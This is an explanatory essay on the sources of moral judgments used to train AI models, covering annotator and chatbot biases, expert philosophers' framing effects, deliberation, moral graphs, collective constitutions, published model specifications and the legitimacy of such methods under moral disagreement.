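A judge of moral labels could easily be biased itself. Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots favoured inaction more strongly than people did, so a chatbot acting as judge might mark labels that favour action as suspect. The weighting would then strengthen omission bias. Without agreed answers to moral cases, the developer could not use 20 examples to discover the problem.

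Framing effects are difficult for a different reason. Choosing the certain option in the disease problem isn't biased in itself, and a judge who sees one person's choice under one wording can't tell whether that person would have chosen differently under the other. Using both wordings equally often is a better remedy, because it lets the developer estimate the effect without deciding which programme is right.

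The method is most contentious when the supposed bias may be a value. Suppose three of four annotators advise against pushing the man off the footbridge. If the judge attributes their advice to omission bias and sets D at 0.9 for their labels and 0.2 for the fourth annotator's, the reward model will favour pushing by 3.7, as in the earlier example. What looks like a technical adjustment will have let the judge's opinion about doing and allowing harm overrule a large majority.

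Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for probability puzzles, which have a mathematically correct answer. It is much weaker for omission bias, because experiments have documented the bias but haven't shown that it is an error.

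## Would experts, deliberation or written principles give better data?

Correcting ordinary people's judgments is hard enough that a developer might prefer another source. Philosophers have spent years studying moral cases, people who deliberate have time to catch their own mistakes, and a written principle doesn't change when someone rewords a question. But lay judgments are easier to collect in numbers large enough to cover a wide range of situations, and they come from the people who will have to live with the results.

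### Are professional philosophers less biased?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. Their second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance to resist this effect. It compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields, and used cases that most philosophers would recognise.

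In problems modelled on the disease problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% when the options mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The effect size (Cohen's d) was about 1.1 for philosophers and 1.0 for the others, close to the 1.2 in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

Participants also rated the switch case and a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first, and 56% when it came second. Order seemed to matter less to the other philosophers (42% against 52%), but there were only 99 specialists, so the difference between the groups could be chance.

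Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the framing and order effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew about framing effects.

The results also count against one defence of people's answers to the disease problem, that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If that explained the effect, people should answer each wording the same way whether they see it first or second. But people who had just answered a problem in one wording then gave answers to a second problem, in the other wording, that were less typical of that wording, as if the first had anchored them.

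Horvath and Wiegmann's results were slightly more favorable to ethicists. Framing affected ethicists overall, and although the effect was smaller than for laypeople, the difference could be due to chance. But in the shark case, the choice between the saving and killing wordings clearly affected only the laypeople. They add that nobody could have predicted without an experiment which biases ethicists would resist.

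The philosopher Regina Rini has questioned what such experiments show about experts. She argues that someone who has taught trolley cases for years should remember their view, so the philosophers who shifted may be those who never had a settled one. To check this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers in 2015 whether their opinions were stable, and those who said yes shifted as much as the rest. Rini replies that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable. If she is right, some experts may be steady, but a developer would have to find them with repeated questions and frame pairs, as with lay annotators.

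Another objection is that people who change their rating of a second case may have learned something from the first. This is less plausible for a question asked at the end, when everyone has read every case. In the 2012 study, that question was about the doctrine of double effect, on which harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports how many philosophers endorsed it after reading the cases in different orders. Some orders encouraged people to rate the cases in a pair differently, and others encouraged them to rate the cases alike:

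| Philosophers | Endorsed it after an order favouring different ratings | Endorsed it after an order favouring equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, trolley pair reordered | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, trolley pair and a second pair reordered | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, two pairs reordered, ethics PhDs only | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, trolley pair reordered | 59% | 62% |

The 2012 figures suggest that many philosophers chose a principle to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had influenced. That would be a problem for a developer who wanted to collect principles from experts instead of verdicts. But the effect did not appear in 2015, when the questionnaire contained different cases, so the evidence that order affects principles is much weaker than the evidence that it affects verdicts.

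Resisting framing is also only one part of good judgment. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that if philosophers understand moral problems better than other people, then, other things being equal, they are also better judges of them. A philosopher might be swayed as easily as anyone else by whether a question says "saved" or "killed", and still notice a conflict of interest that most annotators would miss.

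Experts cost more than laypeople, but cost is not the main obstacle to using them. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) offered academics and clergy $250 each to judge ethical advice. Seventeen supplied 110 usable answers, at about $39 each, compared with about $3 for laypeople. At the experts' rate, labeling each of the 130,000 examples in ETHICS once would cost about $5 million, which a leading AI company could afford.

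Deciding which experts to ask is harder. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about how strongly four duties, such as respect for autonomy, applied in each case. It needed one answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A biopsy can show which of two dermatologists is right about a mole, but no comparable test exists for ethicists. A developer who picks one ethicist over another therefore relies on their own moral opinion, which is what collecting other people's judgments was supposed to avoid.

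### Can people recognise good moral advice?

Some researchers have suggested that chatbots are becoming moral experts. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The 900 raters, recruited online, found the chatbot's advice slightly "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct", in *Scientific American*'s words. If the chatbot really gives better advice, a developer could use its judgments as training data instead of paying annotators.

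Maier, one of the researchers who found omission bias in chatbots, told Dolan that high ratings don't mean the advice is sounder. The raters had no independent way to check which answer was correct. If they shared a bias towards inaction, advice with the same bias would have seemed wiser to them. Raters who see only single replies also can't tell whether a chatbot contradicts itself when a question is reworded. Developers train chatbots to write replies that people rate highly, so high ratings are partly a result of that training.

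Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of style by showing GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They also asked people with more relevant training. When participants chose between the two pieces of advice without knowing the source, laypeople picked the chatbot's 60% of the time, business students 51% and the panel of academics and clergy 56%. The panel's figure is very uncertain (95% interval about 34% to 75%) because only eleven of its members took part in this comparison. The panel's choices don't suggest that experts saw serious flaws that laypeople missed, but the sample is too small to rule that out.

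In a second experiment, 46% of choices favoured Appiah when participants didn't know who had written what, and 53% when they did. The advice was the same in both cases, so its quality can't explain the seven-point difference. *A moral Turing test* found a similar prejudice against judgments that people believed came from AI, whoever had written them. People based that belief partly on length and typing errors.

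Writing style may affect ratings too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral explanations by GPT-4 and by university students, and rated GPT-4's more highly. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the result to GPT-4's style. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour polished moral prose regardless of what it recommends.

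### Does thinking longer help?

Perhaps ordinary people would give better judgments if they reflected first. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory predicts that quick, effortless thinking tends to produce verdicts based on rights and duties, while slower thinking tends to favour whatever saves the most people. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) tested this by combining 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. Some studies encouraged reflection by telling people to think carefully or making them wait. Others hindered it with a deadline, a tiring task beforehand, or a pattern of dots to remember while answering.

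On average, reflection moved people slightly in the predicted direction, but the effect was not statistically significant. The result was the same for dilemmas like the footbridge case, which supporters of the theory consider the best test. In twelve of the studies, with 2,577 participants, Rehren also estimated concern for the outcome and reluctance to harm separately, in case reflection strengthened both and the two changes cancelled out. Reflection had no significant effect on either.

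Rehren's result weakens the case for treating slower answers as more accurate, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal might lead a developer to do. It equally weakens the worry that annotators who work quickly will give systematically different verdicts on sacrificing one person for several. Reflection could still correct individual mistakes without favouring either side overall, and we can't infer much about the effects of a day of discussion from a task in which people memorise dots for a few seconds.

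Discussion can expose people to the other wording of a problem, which thinking alone often doesn't. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman had people discuss problems that included the disease problem. The framing effect largely disappeared in groups whose members had read different wordings. A developer could copy this by giving annotators different wordings of a case before they talk. This wouldn't remove a bias that all the annotators share, such as a tendency to overlook harm from inaction.

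Agreement after a discussion is not evidence of accuracy either. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group, then revised it in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The experiment, which the researchers repeated with a virtual citizens' assembly, shows that people can find wording they mostly accept. But they might all be wrong, or the wording might be vague enough to hide their dispute.

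### Collecting reasons as well as verdicts

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collect people's reasons and arrange them in a "moral graph". A participant first tells a chatbot how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asks what matters in such a situation and summarises the answer as a value, describing what someone who held it would pay attention to. Other participants then read about a person who moves from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. Each "yes" supports a link between the two values. The system is meant to follow the values that the links favour for that kind of situation.

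In a trial with 500 Americans, about 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked first. Values that came from relevant experience, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had chosen experts in advance.

A moral graph contains much more information than a preference pair. If several people prefer a reply that recommends waiting over one that recommends treatment, their stated values could show whether they care about the patient's consent or just dislike intervening. But lay people also make a moral judgment when they decide whether someone has become wiser, and the wording of the story could influence it. Participants' feeling of being represented is evidence of legitimacy, but it isn't evidence that their judgments are unbiased, and the researchers did not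 test the method with frame pairs.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) instead asked the public for principles. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project turned the widely supported ones into a constitution. A model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on a constitution written at Anthropic, and showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and disability. Social bias here concerns stereotypes, so the result doesn't show whether the model had less framing or omission bias.

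The project is a limited example of deliberation because participants voted on statements without discussing them, and the researchers decided how much agreement a proposal needed, which duplicates to remove and how to phrase the result. Still, asking for principles gives a small group far more influence over a model's behaviour than asking for verdicts, and a panel could discuss a few dozen rules but never 44,000 pairs of replies.

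### What written principles leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, and both now rely on judgment more than on detailed rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a few absolute limits and otherwise explains how the company wants Claude to act and why. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

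Some evidence suggests that explanations are better training material than verdicts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test with fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test but not in separate audits. A developer who trains only on verdicts about particular cases might similarly get a model that handles only those cases well. But the experiments did not test whether moral advice stays the same when the wording changes.

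People need moral intuition to write and apply principles, so written principles don't replace it. Drafters have to decide, for instance, how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and distinguishes this from stepping in to prevent harm it hasn't been asked to address. Its absolute limits also restrict only Claude's own actions, so they forbid helping with a biological weapons attack but don't require Claude to prevent one. One reason the constitution gives is that Claude can then always obey every limit at once by refusing.

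A psychologist who found the same asymmetry in annotators' labels might call it omission bias. A published document includes a reason for the asymmetry, so critics can argue with it, which nobody can do with thousands of separate preference pairs. But the drafters may have found that reason convincing partly because they share the intuition.

An annotator or an AI system still has to apply written principles to each case. "Minimise harm" doesn't determine whether a reply that recommends waiting is more harmful than one that recommends a treatment with rare side effects. If annotators decide, their omission bias can affect the label just as it can without written principles. If an AI system decides, it may have the same bias or a stronger one, since people's judgments have also shaped how it interprets "harm".

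Claude models have shown such biases despite having a written constitution. Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in Claude 3.5 and other chatbots, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall yes–no effect that Huang reported. Both models predate the 2026 constitution, and no experiment has isolated the effect of a constitution on these biases. A principle could address the problem directly, for example by requiring the same recommendation whether a question describes the people saved or the people killed. Developers could then ask the model both versions of a question to check whether it follows the principle.

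### Would people who disagree have a reason to accept the result?

Moral disagreement would remain a problem even if the source of judgments were unbiased. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail people who reasonably disagree with a system's decisions. By reasonable disagreement they mean a conflict between moral outlooks that are each coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as tolerance and respect for individual rights. They are mainly concerned with systems that decide matters for a whole society, such as who receives an organ or whom driverless cars put at risk.

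According to Schuster and Kilov, someone who disagrees with a decision can have reason to accept it either because the system is likely to be right or because the decision came from a fair political procedure. Patients defer to surgeons for the first kind of reason, and voters accept losing an election for the second. Schuster and Kilov ask only for a good reason of either kind, which doesn't have to be one that nobody could reject.

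To show why the first kind is missing, they compare moral judgment with face recognition. Crowdworkers label clear photographs, and a model trained on the labels can then identify the same people in photographs too blurred for any human to recognise. We can trust the model because testers can check it on blurred photographs of people whose identities are known. Nobody has known answers to controversial moral questions, so we can't check whether what a model learned from easy cases applies to hard ones. If most people wrongly believed that cars should endanger the old to protect the young, a model trained on their judgments would learn their mistake.

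Schuster and Kilov think crowdsourcing also fails as a political procedure, although it looks more promising there. Suppose the public disagrees about whether a history of drug abuse should lower a patient's place on an organ waiting list. Before a referendum, people can debate a definite policy, and each voter knows what a vote does. Crowdworkers who judge individual patients don't know what policy a model will learn from their answers, and can't find out afterwards how any one answer affected it. RLHF annotators are in the same position, and paying a more representative group of them would not fix this.

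The argument is weaker against written principles. People can read a constitution, debate it and vote on it before training begins. They can't foresee every way a model will apply it, just as they can't foresee how judges will apply a new law. Citizens can still have good reason to accept the law, because courts can correct bad applications and a legislature can amend the text.

Schuster and Kilov could answer that some people would reasonably object to letting an AI system apply the principles at all. They consider a test on which a procedure is legitimate if everyone affected has some good reason to accept it, and they think crowdsourcing would fail this test if even one person had no such reason. But someone could object just as deeply to settling organ allocation by referendum, which Schuster and Kilov regard as plainly legitimate, so the test seems too strict.

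This reply supports principles that a public body adopts, if people can appeal particular decisions and change the text. It gives little support to current constitutions and specifications, which companies write and can revise without anyone else's consent. Even in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the participants couldn't make Anthropic use the principles they had voted for.
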